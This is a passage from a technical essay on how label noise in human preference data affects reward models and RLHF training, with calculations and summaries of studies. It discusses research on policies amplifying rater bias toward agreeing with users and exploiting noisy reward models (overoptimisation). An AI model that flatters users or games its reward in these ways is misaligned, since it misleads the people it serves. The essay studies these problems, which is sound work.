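Accuracy holds up because it depends only on which answer scores higher. As long as ε is below 0.5, flips move p toward one half but not past it, so a reward model with enough data would rank every pair as before. The models do become less confident, however. Shen and colleagues found that as they flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the chosen answer would win concentrated around 0.5 in every dataset and at every model size, though to different extents. The Anthropic and LMSYS models reached that point sooner than the others, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the Anthropic labels may have been noisier to begin with.

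Shen and colleagues also measured calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with how often the predicted answer won. On UltraFeedback, the error fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. This suggests that the original reward model was overconfident, because flattening a well-calibrated model would have made it too cautious and raised the error. The lower error doesn't mean that the noisy reward model is more useful. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can reach zero calibration error by always predicting the average label, which here means giving each answer in a pair a 50% chance of winning.

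Later work has found the same pattern and measured the gaps directly. Wu trained two reward models on the Anthropic data, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at a swap rate of about 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. Accuracy was a poor indicator of this shrinkage. With 10% of labels swapped, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the model's preference changed on 11% of pairs, because the changes that corrected errors almost offset those that introduced them.

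If a reward model fit the noisy labels exactly, a gap of 3 would halve at a flip rate of about 0.15, and a very small gap would halve at 0.25. The smaller model's result is consistent with this, but the larger model's gaps shrank more slowly than the formula allows. The formula is therefore a rough guide to real reward models, and for some of them it overstates how much noise limits a bias.

Wu's results also give some support to the idea that noise leaves surface features with more influence. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. Labels that noisy carry no information, even about length, so the correlation must come from the network or the way it trains. The two figures use different measures of correlation, so the size of the rise is approximate. Correlation also doesn't measure how much length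 affected the reward, and with scores this compressed the effect may have been small. Still, a developer can't assume that a reward model trained on very noisy labels is neutral between features.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests the effect of label noise on a larger model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on graded comparisons. Its RewardBench score fell from 0.843 without noise to 0.757 when half the training labels were random. For two-way choices, random labels would be right half the time, so this would correspond to a flip rate of 0.25.

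Noise seems to affect the final policy more when there is no separate reward model. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the quality of models trained with DPO fell steadily as the flip rate rose. Flattening may be one reason, since smaller gaps move the policy less. Another may be that DPO can fit individual wrong labels.

### Why disagreement gives the penalty its force

The best argument for the cap comes from the case where raters never disagree. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers, one of which raters always prefer. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. An infinite gap divided by any finite β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, is still infinite, so the optimal policy never gives the losing answer, however strong the penalty.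 The penalty restrains the policy less as preferences get closer to unanimous.

Labels are often unanimous even when opinion is divided. If 80% of raters prefer an answer and three raters judge the pair, all three choose it about half the time. Most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, and with one label there can be no disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed this problem with three possible answers and one recorded comparison for each pair. DPO learned to always give the winning answer at every penalty strength they tried.

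Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version for DPO in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that each answer appears in only one comparison and that the policy can set each answer's probability separately. Under these assumptions, every best fit drives the probability of the rejected answers to zero. The coefficient β can slow this but can't change the result.

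Disagreement in the labels keeps the reward gap between two answers finite, whether it comes from real differences of opinion or from random mistakes. If raters unanimously prefer one answer but 20% of the labels are flipped, the gap is 1.39 instead of infinite. Because the gap is finite, the KL penalty can limit how strongly the policy favors the preferred answer. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the preferred one 80% of the time, and raising β brings that closer to half.

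This protection matters less for a slight bias. A 55-to-45 lean produces a reward gap of only 0.2 in clean data, so the KL penalty already restrains it, and the gap is far below the ceiling of 1.39. Noise helps only by multiplying that gap by roughly 1 − 2ε. The ceiling mainly restrains preferences that almost all raters share, many of which the developer wants the policy to learn. It also allows large amplification at the penalties that Slocum and colleagues describe as typical. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1.39 still multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 4 to the power of 10, or about a million.

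Random flips may not cap the reward model's scores at all if the model can memorise its data. When a pair has only one label, flipping it leaves the pair with a unanimous label for the wrong answer. Flattening happens when the model treats many similar pairs alike, so that right and wrong labels for the same kind of comparison partly cancel out. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this is partly why RLHF with a separate reward model is more robust than DPO. In practice, reward models underfit their data, which keeps their scores finite, while DPO does not train a separate reward model.

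*Label smoothing* produces the same ceiling deliberately, without relying on raters to make mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a version for reward models that treats each recorded choice as correct with probability 1 − α and wrong with probability α. The loss for each pair becomes

−(1 − α) · log σ(gap) − α · log(1 − σ(gap))

where the gap is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. For a unanimous pair, this loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 1 − α, which means a gap of ln((1 − α)/α). When raters are divided, averaging the loss over their choices gives a best-fitting probability of α + (1 − 2α)p. This is the flip formula with α in place of ε. Smoothing therefore has the same average effect as random flips, but it applies to every label, so it limits the gap even on a pair that the model has memorised.

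Wang and colleagues tried soft labels on the tenth of the Anthropic data with the strongest preferences. With ordinary labels, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the loss on held-out data rose. They interpret this as the reward model learning surface patterns. With soft labels, the training loss could not reach zero, and performance improved significantly.

Smoothing at α = 0.1 would cap every gap at 2.2 in data without slips. When the data already contain slips, the two effects multiply. In the running example, a flip rate of 0.2 and smoothing of 0.1 together leave 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of the original lean. At β = 0.1, agreement would then rise to 22.5%, compared with 27% with the noise alone. Small gaps that reflect quality also shrink by 52%. Noise-corrected losses instead use an estimate of the flip rate to recover the original gaps, which also restores the raters' lean.

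## Whether a flatter reward means weaker optimisation

In the running example, flipping a fifth of the labels cuts the final share of agreeing answers from 45% to 27% if β stays at 0.1. If the developer also lowers β to 0.06, the share returns to 45%, because the optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the agreement bonus to β, and both have fallen to 60% of their old values.

Flatter rewards therefore lead to less drift if the developer fixes the length of training, the reward scale and β in advance. Several common practices adjust one of these in response to how training goes, or make the reward scale irrelevant.

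### Choosing β by its results

Developers often pick β by trying several values. Ouyang and colleagues compared KL coefficients by how highly people rated the resulting answers. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both did badly, and those around 0.01 to 0.02 did best. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes choosing the coefficient ad hoc, to reach a range of KL divergence that seemed reasonable. More recently, *RLBFF* describes choosing 0.01 over 0.05.

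If label noise flattens the reward, the policy improves less at the old β, so a search of this kind will tend to settle on a lower β. Suppose the developer lowers β until a quality gap of 3 has the same effect as it had with clean labels. A flip rate of 0.2 shrinks that gap to 1.22, so β must fall from 0.1 to about 0.041. If the reward model's bonus for agreement has shrunk in the same proportion, agreement returns to 45%. If the bonus has shrunk less, to 0.12, agreement reaches 68%, which is higher than with clean labels.

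Human ratings may not reveal amplified bias, because the people who judge the final model can share the biases of those who labelled the training data. Ziegler and colleagues used the same labelling company for both and called this "perilous", since a good score shows only that training has fitted those labellers' judgements. If the judges favour agreement, a lower β looks better partly because the model agrees more.

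Developers can also approximate the optimal policy for a different β after training by combining the next-token scores of the trained and reference models. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this earlier result during DPO to raise or lower β for individual pairs, then sets the next step's β to the batch average.

In DPO, β affects the speed of training as well as the optimum. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that DPO's β equals the KL coefficient divided by a measure of how noisy the raters' choices are. Keeping β fixed while the labels get noisier therefore amounts to a stronger KL penalty, which supports the argument for a cap. But β also multiplies the gradient, so a very low β makes training slow. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent at a fixed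 learning rate. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, while at the smallest values the model barely moved. In this experiment, lowering β increased drift only down to about 0.003. A developer who lowers β from 0.1 to 0.06 stays well above that threshold, though the threshold depends on the learning rate and the optimiser.

### Holding the KL divergence fixed

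Some developers set a target for the KL divergence and let β vary. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. Their controller measures the relative error

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

and then updates the coefficient:

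new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 · e)

When the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is below the target, e is negative and β falls by at most 2% per update. With clean labels and β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the running example is 0.41 nats from the reference policy. A flip rate of 0.2 reduces this to 0.12 nats. A controller with a target of 0.41 nats would then lower β to 0.06, without any information about the label noise. This would take at least 26 updates and return agreement to 45%.

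The same holds for any uniform shrinkage of the rewards. With a fixed KL target, the optimal policy is the one with the highest average reward within a given distance of the reference policy. Multiplying every reward by 0.6 does not change which policy that is. Uneven flattening can change it, because large quality gaps shrink by a greater proportion than a slight rater bias, and more of the permitted movement may then go toward the bias.

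A KL target does limit drift, but the limit comes from the target, and label noise adds nothing to it.

### Normalising rewards

Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the reward model so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference policy's answers, to keep the scale the same each time they retrained the model. If noise multiplies every gap between scores by 0.6, their standard deviation also falls to 60% of its original value, so the rescaling cancels the shrinkage. Any given β then leads to the same policy as it would with clean labels.

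*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes normalising rewards by the mean and standard deviation of each training batch to keep the gradients stable. The answers in each batch come from the policy being trained, so the reward scale changes as the policy does. Subtracting the mean alone doesn't change the scale. The book-summarising project shifted its scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, which left the differences between scores unchanged.

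Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, normalises rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has ten equally good answers, one of which agrees with the user and earns a bonus b. The average bonus is 0.1b and the standard deviation is 0.3b, so the agreeing answer scores 0.9b/0.3b = 3 and each of the others scores −0.33. These scores are the same whether b is 0.2, 0.12 or 0.001. GRPO does not divide the KL penalty by the standard deviation, so the penalty stays the same when the bonus shrinks.

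Real answers also differ in quality, which usually accounts for most of the standard deviation. The lean therefore has little effect on prompts where some answers are much better than others, and more effect where all the answers are about equally good.

Normalisation does not fully undo the effect of label noise. A reward model trained on limited data makes random errors in its scores, and flipped labels shrink the real differences between answers but not these errors. Suppose the real differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors one of 0.5. With clean labels, the total standard deviation is 1.12, and a bonus of 0.2 becomes 0.18 after normalisation. If flips reduce the real differences to 0.6 and the bonus to 0.12 while the errors stay the same, the total is 0.78 and the normalised bonus is 0.15. The bonus and the quality gaps both fall by 14%, compared with 40% without normalisation.

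### Selecting by rank

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking them without changing their order doesn't affect which answer it selects. Given the same set of equally good answers, a reward model with a bonus of 0.12 and one with a bonus of 0.2 lead to the same selection. In the running example with 16 draws, the selected answer agrees with the user 81% of the time, with or without the flips.

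Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, however small the gaps between its scores. In reinforcement learning, small gaps can slow training even when the ranking is correct.

In practice noise also changes some rankings, as Wu's experiments with swapped labels showed. These ranking errors can weaken best-of-n, but they make it worse at finding both good answers and agreeing ones.

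### Correcting the loss for label noise

A developer who knows the flip rate can remove the flattening during training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the ordinary loss for a pair, L(A over B) = −log σ(gap), where the gap is the amount by which the model favours A. If the recorded choice is A over B and labels flip with probability ε, the corrected loss is

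[(1 − ε) · L(A over B) − ε · L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing shrinks the reward gaps by adding a small amount of the loss for the opposite label, whereas the corrected loss enlarges them by subtracting it.

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. If raters really chose A, the record shows A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. In the average of the corrected loss over these two cases, the L(B over A) terms cancel, and the coefficients of L(A over B) sum to ((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. Dividing by 1 − 2ε restores the loss to its original scale, but Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the best-fitting model is the same without the division.

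In the running example, the recorded split is 53 to 47 in favour of agreement. Under the corrected loss with ε = 0.2, the weight on the agreeing answer winning is

(0.8 × 0.53 − 0.2 × 0.47) / 0.6 = 0.55

and the weight on the other answer winning is 0.45. The model therefore fits the raters' original 55-to-45 split, the bonus returns to 0.20, and at β = 0.1 agreement returns to 45%. The same calculation returns a flattened quality gap of 1.22 to 3. The formula contains only the flip rate and the recorded choices, so it has no way to restore one gap and leave the other flattened.

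Overestimating the flip rate ε can make the bias larger than it was in the raters' choices. If the developer assumes 0.2 but the real rate is 0.1, the corrected bonus is 0.27, and agreement rises to 62%. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their proofs and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

They tested the method by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier chose the better of two continuations, and they then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward according to the classifier was:

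| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO, noisy labels | 0.88 |
| DPO with label smoothing, noisy labels | 0.83 |
| DPO with the corrected loss, noisy labels | 0.99 |

The correction also helped when PPO was used with a separately trained reward model. Noise lowered the average reward from 0.99 to 0.78, and the corrected loss raised it to 0.94. The labels clearly favoured positive sentiment, so the experiment does not test how well the method recovers a slight preference. But it shows that heavy random noise need not limit how far a model moves toward a feature that the labels favour.

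Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to reach the same accuracy, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. On Anthropic's public preference data, where the true flip rate is unknown, setting ε to 0.1 worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing.

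### Evidence that flat rewards slow training

The best evidence on the other side comes from Razin and colleagues, who studied how quickly a policy learns from different reward models. They define *reward variance* as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's answers to one prompt. Low variance means the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

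They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

with other factors that depend on the policy, the size of the improvement and the KL coefficient. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, because a policy gradient depends on some answers scoring better than others. The gradient could in principle grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too.

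Shrinking every gap to 60% of its size reduces the variance to 36%, which raises this minimum time by about 40%. If every gap shrinks to a fifth, as small gaps do at ε = 0.4, the minimum time is 2.9 times as long. The bound applies to any measure of the answers, including a score of 1 for agreeing with the user and 0 otherwise, so it limits both how quickly a bias can spread and how quickly quality can improve.

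Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained five reward models on its choices, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. They also made a reward model that ranked every answer correctly but had low variance, by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against each reward model for six epochs, with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and three runs per reward model.

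| Reward model | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Half the prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.555 | 64% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

The shrunken version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models did better than ArmoRM itself. Across all the reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward after one epoch and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

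These results show that a flat reward can slow training, but none of the reward models was trained on randomly flipped labels. Shrinking the scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts is also far more drastic than reducing them to 60% on all prompts. Whether the reduction is uniform matters because Razin and colleagues normalised every reward model before training, which they describe as common practice. They sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts and divided the scores by the standard deviation of all 5,000. This would have cancelled out a uniform reduction, but the artificial one survived because the other half of the prompts kept the overall standard deviation high.

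The pattern also held when they instead divided by the square root of the average reward variance, which gives every reward model the same average variance at the start. Average variance alone therefore cannot explain the remaining differences. One likely reason for them is that half of the prompts still gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

Without normalisation, shrinking the rewards and β by the same factor slows plain gradient descent. If both fall to 60% of their original values, the policy follows the same path toward the same optimum but takes about 1.67 times as long. A higher learning rate compensates for this. Adam, the optimiser that Razin and colleagues used, largely compensates automatically, because it divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size. In preliminary tests, they found that scaling up the rewards did not change their results. They suggest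 that when reward variance is low, random error dominates the estimated gradient, and scaling up the rewards amplifies that error too.

Label noise could have a lasting effect on learning speed if it falls unevenly across prompts. If raters make many more mistakes on difficult questions, the reward model will be flatter on those than on easy ones, and normalising over all prompts together will preserve that difference. The policy would then learn more slowly on the difficult questions and pick up less of both the raters' bias and their knowledge there. GRPO would remove much of this difference too, because it rescales the rewards for each prompt separately.

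## Why more labels remove noise but keep bias

Label noise may also limit how far training amplifies rater bias when the dataset is small. A slight bias is hard to tell from chance, and random flips make it harder, so a reward model trained on a few noisy labels may not learn the bias reliably. This protection weakens as the dataset grows.

### Squared bias and variance

Two equally good answers should get equal scores, so the correct preference between them is one half. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer with probability p = 1/2 + b, and a developer estimates p from p̂, the agreeing answer's share of n independent choices. The expected squared error is

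E[(p̂ − 1/2)²] = b² + p(1 − p)/n

This follows from writing p̂ − 1/2 as b + (p̂ − p) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because p̂ equals p on average. The squared bias, b², stays the same however many labels the developer collects. The variance, p(1 − p)/n, measures how much the estimate varies between datasets, and it shrinks as n grows.

In the running example, b is 0.05, so the squared bias is 0.0025. With 100 comparisons, the variance is about the same size, and the typical error is 7 percentage points. With 10,000 comparisons, the variance is a hundredth of the squared bias, and the typical error is 5 points, almost all of it bias. A flip rate of 0.2 weakens the lean and reduces the bias to 3 points, but extra labels do not reduce it further.

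Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive a similar split for training on a mixture of human labels and labels from an AI judge. They look at the error in the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model. With AI labels alone, the expected squared error is

B² + σ_f²/N

where B is the size of the judge's bias, σ_f² the variance of the gradient from a single AI label, and N the number of AI labels. More AI labels reduce only the variance.

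Their method therefore gives some weight to a smaller set of n human labels. When AI labels are plentiful, the best weight for the human labels is B²/(B² + S/n), where B is the AI judge's bias and S is the part of the human labels' variance that the AI labels cannot predict. This weight approaches 1 as human labels accumulate or the judge's bias grows. Because the method treats human labels as the truth, it can correct an AI judge that agrees with users more than human raters would like, but it does not remove the human raters' own bias.

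### How many labels a small lean needs

The standard error of p̂, its typical distance from p, is about 0.5/√n when the split is close to even. A 51 to 49 lean (b = 0.01) is two standard errors from zero when 0.01 = 2 × 0.5/√n, which gives n = 10,000. At that size, about 98% of datasets would show a lean in the right direction.

If 20% of labels flip, the recorded lean falls to 0.006 and the required number rises to about 28,000. In general,

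n ≈ 1 / ((1 − 2ε) · b)²

so noise multiplies the number of labels by 1/(1 − 2ε)². Chowdhury and colleagues found the same factor for their corrected loss.

| Flip rate ε | Labels needed, compared with clean data | Comparisons for a 55-to-45 lean | Comparisons for a 51-to-49 lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 400 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 630 | 15,600 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times | 1,100 | 27,800 |
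| 0.3 | 6.3 times | 2,500 | 62,500 |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.45 | 100 times | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |

A comparison counts towards these totals only if one answer has the favoured feature and the other lacks it. If one in ten pairs in a dataset of 160,000 qualifies, that leaves 16,000 comparisons. This is enough to detect a 51-to-49 lean in clean data, but not at a flip rate of 0.2. It is enough to detect a 55-to-45 lean even at a flip rate of 0.4.

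A reward model fits whatever split the data contain, even if the lean is smaller than the two standard errors conventionally required to call it real. A small dataset can therefore exaggerate the lean as easily as hide it. With 400 clean comparisons in the running example, the splits one standard error below and above the true one are 52.5% and 57.5%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would agree 23% of the time at the lower split and 70% at the higher. With 40,000 comparisons, this range narrows to 43–48%. More labels make the outcome more predictable, but they do not bring it closer to the original 10%.

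Collecting several labels for each pair can undo the flattening. Suppose five raters judge every pair independently, a fifth of their choices are recorded wrongly, and the developer keeps the majority's choice. Each recorded choice has a 53% chance of favouring agreement, but the majority's choice has a 55.6% chance, slightly more than the raters' real 55%.

### When leans cancel

Raters' opposite leans cancel to the extent that they balance. If half the raters choose agreeing answers 55% of the time and the other half choose them 45% of the time, the overall split is even. If the first group makes up 60% of the raters instead, the split is 51 to 49 in favor of agreeing answers.

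This cancellation depends on both groups labelling the same kinds of prompt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the shift in raters' preferences vary with the type of prompt, since a cause such as stress might matter for some prompts and not others. If raters who like a confident tone label the medical questions, and raters who dislike it label the coding questions, their preferences could cancel in the dataset's average. A reward model that takes the prompt as input could still learn to favour a confident tone in medical answers and penalise it in coding answers.

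An error also cancels if it is unrelated to any feature of the answers. For example, a rater might skip reading a fifth of the pairs and pick the answer on the left of the screen. This habit is consistent, but it favours no feature of the text if the software places answers at random. Half of those picks are right by chance, so the effect is the same as a flip rate of 0.1. If the software always placed the longer answer on the left, the same habit would train the reward model to favour longer answers.

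A rater who scores every answer one point too high has no effect on a Bradley–Terry reward model, because the extra point cancels out when two answers' scores are compared. But if the rater adds the point only to agreeing answers, those answers gain an advantage over the others, and the reward model learns that bias.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests the effect of balanced errors like these. Its training labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). To simulate raters who misjudge the strength of a preference, the researchers moved labels up or down one level with equal probability. They call this "systematic shift noise", although its direction is random. A shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reverses a preference.

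The reward model scored 0.846 on RewardBench when every label had been changed this way, compared with 0.843 on the original labels. When only some labels were changed, it scored between 0.808 and 0.829. On RM-Bench, another benchmark, scores ranged from 0.647 to 0.673, compared with 0.654 for the original labels. Errors can therefore be very common and do little harm if they are small and balanced. The experiment did not test errors that consistently favor one kind of answer. If every rater moved the label one level toward the agreeing answer, ties would become preferences for agreement, and slight preferences for the other answer would become ties.

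### Raters who work under the same conditions

Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that raters share, even if the raters never influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this bias from correlation between raters' judgements, which can arise when raters work for the same company, see the same distressing material or follow the same instructions. In their model, correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes each additional label less informative.

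They measure the loss with the *design effect*, a standard correction from survey statistics:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between raters in the same group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9. A workforce of 1,000 raters who each supply one label is then worth about 48 independent raters. At a correlation of 0.2, it is worth about 25.

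With 48 effective raters, the standard error is about 7 points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 independent raters. An auditor could easily miss a 3-point shift in such data, but the reward model would still learn it on average. Hiring more people at the same sites barely helps, because the five groups in this example can never be equivalent to more than 50 independent raters, however large they grow. Errors that a whole group happens to share therefore behave much like bias until the developer adds new groups.

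Checks that compare raters with one another can also miss a shared bias, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that standard quality control based on agreement does not remove it. A rater who resists the bias will disagree with colleagues slightly more often, so dropping the raters with the lowest agreement might strengthen it.

Their paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit but does not measure an effect. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings and delay any redirection. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, with little from ranking model answers, and nobody has directly measured the correlation between RLHF raters. The audit would look for preferences that drift during a working session or change for many raters at once after an operational change. The hypothesis would be weaker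 if preferences stayed stable after accounting for prompt topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Testing whether the drift grows with exposure to distressing content would require rater-level data that AI companies keep private.

### Memorised noise

The calculations so far treat the reward model as an average over many similar comparisons. A neural network trained on limited data can also memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, which leaves fixed random errors in the scores of particular answers. Selecting for high scores favours answers whose scores were raised by these errors. Among 16 equally good answers whose scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring answer has an error of about +0.9 on average. Among 1,000 answers, that average is about +1.6, eight times the bonus for agreement in the running example.

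Memorised errors can reduce how much best-of-n amplifies a small bias. In the running example, the best of 16 answers is an agreeing one 81% of the time if scores depend only on agreement. With errors of this size added, this falls to about 18%, because most selections then depend on the errors.

With the KL-penalised optimum, by contrast, errors that follow the same distribution in agreeing and non-agreeing answers multiply the average of exp(r/β) equally in both groups, so they cancel out of the ratio. At β = 0.1 the policy still agrees 45% of the time, although it also moves much further from the reference policy because it favours answers whose errors raise their reward. A developer who held the KL divergence at the example's 0.41 nats would need a β of about 0.55, and agreement would reach only 14%. Noise can therefore limit bias when the KL divergence is held fixed, but it also limits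 improvement in quality, and the effect fades as the developer collects more labels and the errors shrink.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels and that policy optimisation then amplifies the errors. They estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels. It flagged between 1.4% of labels (PKU-SafeRLHF) and 47.8% (SHP), with 39.0% in Anthropic's data. Like rates of disagreement between raters, these figures probably overstate how often raters slip. They are also a poor measure of bias that raters share, because Cleanlab looks for labels that contradict a model's predictions, and a model trained on biased labels will tend to predict the bias.

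The same difficulty may affect the remedy that Pan and colleagues propose, which trains the reward model without the labels that conflict with those on similar answers. This should remove isolated mistakes. But a bias that raters share is consistent across similar answers, so it would probably survive the filter, and the filter could treat labels that go against the bias as mistakes.

### Early experiments on noisy reward models

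Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested how a policy exploits a noisy reward model. As a stand-in for the true reward, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They used it to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then flipped 25% of the labels. They trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on these labels for five epochs, which gave the models repeated chances to learn the mistakes. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

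Coste and colleagues were looking for *overoptimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. With best-of-n and clean labels, they found it hard to observe within their limit of 12,500 answers per prompt, so they used the noisy labels to make it visible. Policies trained with PPO against a single reward model could end up producing long, repetitive answers.

As a remedy, they trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and compared their scores. The scores differed much more after training on noisy labels. In best-of-n with noisy labels, taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for differences between the scores prevented overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did not. Compared with a single reward model, combining the five improved the final true reward by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones.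 In a further test with 35% of labels wrong and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the combined reward models still did better than a single one.

These methods work where the reward models disagree. All five learned from the same raters, so they would probably all pick up any bias those raters share, and taking the lowest score would leave most of it in place. Coste and colleagues did not test this, because the errors they added favoured no feature.

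Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compared several kinds of noise. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and to act as a helpful assistant. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels and judged the results. They then added noise in three ways:

- **Random noise** flips each label with a fixed probability.
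- **Stochastic noise** makes mistakes more likely when the two answers have similar true rewards.
- **Gaussian noise** adds a random error to each answer's true reward, then picks the answer with the higher total.

At equal rates of wrong labels, all three did similar harm. Below a noise rate of 30%, a further 10 points of noise lowered the model's win rate against its starting point by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The steeper fall is consistent with the sample-size formula, in which the number of labels needed rises much faster at high flip rates. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons. Strengthening the KL penalty generally did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

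Gao and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters more than its type, but none of the types they tested consistently favored one kind of answer. Even the Gaussian errors have the same average for both answers, so that average cancels in the comparison. Noise that favored one kind of answer would make a large difference to bias. Suppose raters split evenly on pairs of equally good answers. Flipping 5% of the labels at random leaves the split even, but changing 5% of the labels from the non-agreeing answer to the agreeing one makes it 55 to 45, which is the full lean in the running example.

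### Noise and dataset size in a 2026 experiment

Both of those experiments used models that are small by current standards, and neither was designed to test how the effect of label noise changes as the dataset grows. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on them for one epoch. This gives a reward model less opportunity to memorise each label than the five epochs that Coste and colleagues used.

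They predicted that the greatest achievable improvement in true reward would grow roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. When K is small, it limits the improvement. When K is large, the amount of preference data does. Their proof gives the same upper limit for clean and noisy labels. For noisy labels, they also analyse a simple rule that scores each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. As comparisons accumulate, the answer with the highest score gets arbitrarily close in true reward to the best answer available.

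In the noisy version of the experiment, the labels followed Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the answer with the lower true reward sometimes won. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The predicted trend persisted in the two smaller reward models, though the curve fit slightly less well. For best-of-n, it explained 95.1% of the variation with the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, down from 99.2% with clean labels, and 96.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, down from 98.9%. Aouad and colleagues suggest that it takes more comparisons to average out the noise and make the trend as clear as it is with clean labels.

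The 33.6% differs from the flip rates that flatten rewards because Bradley–Terry choices contain more upsets between answers with similar rewards and fewer between answers with very different rewards. Reward models are designed to fit this pattern, so with enough data one could recover the original reward gaps without correction. The experiment therefore tests whether random variation averages out, but does not test how flattening changes with dataset size. It also selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

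In all three experiments, the same reward model supplied the correct labels and scored the results, so none of the experiments could have detected any bias it had toward length or agreement.

According to the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the KL limit should be loosened as the dataset grows, because a reward model trained on more labels can support more optimisation before its errors dominate. But if the raters share a bias, the extra labels do not reduce it, and the looser limit lets the policy move further towards it. The paper does not discuss this consequence.

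## What happens when random and patterned errors enter policy training

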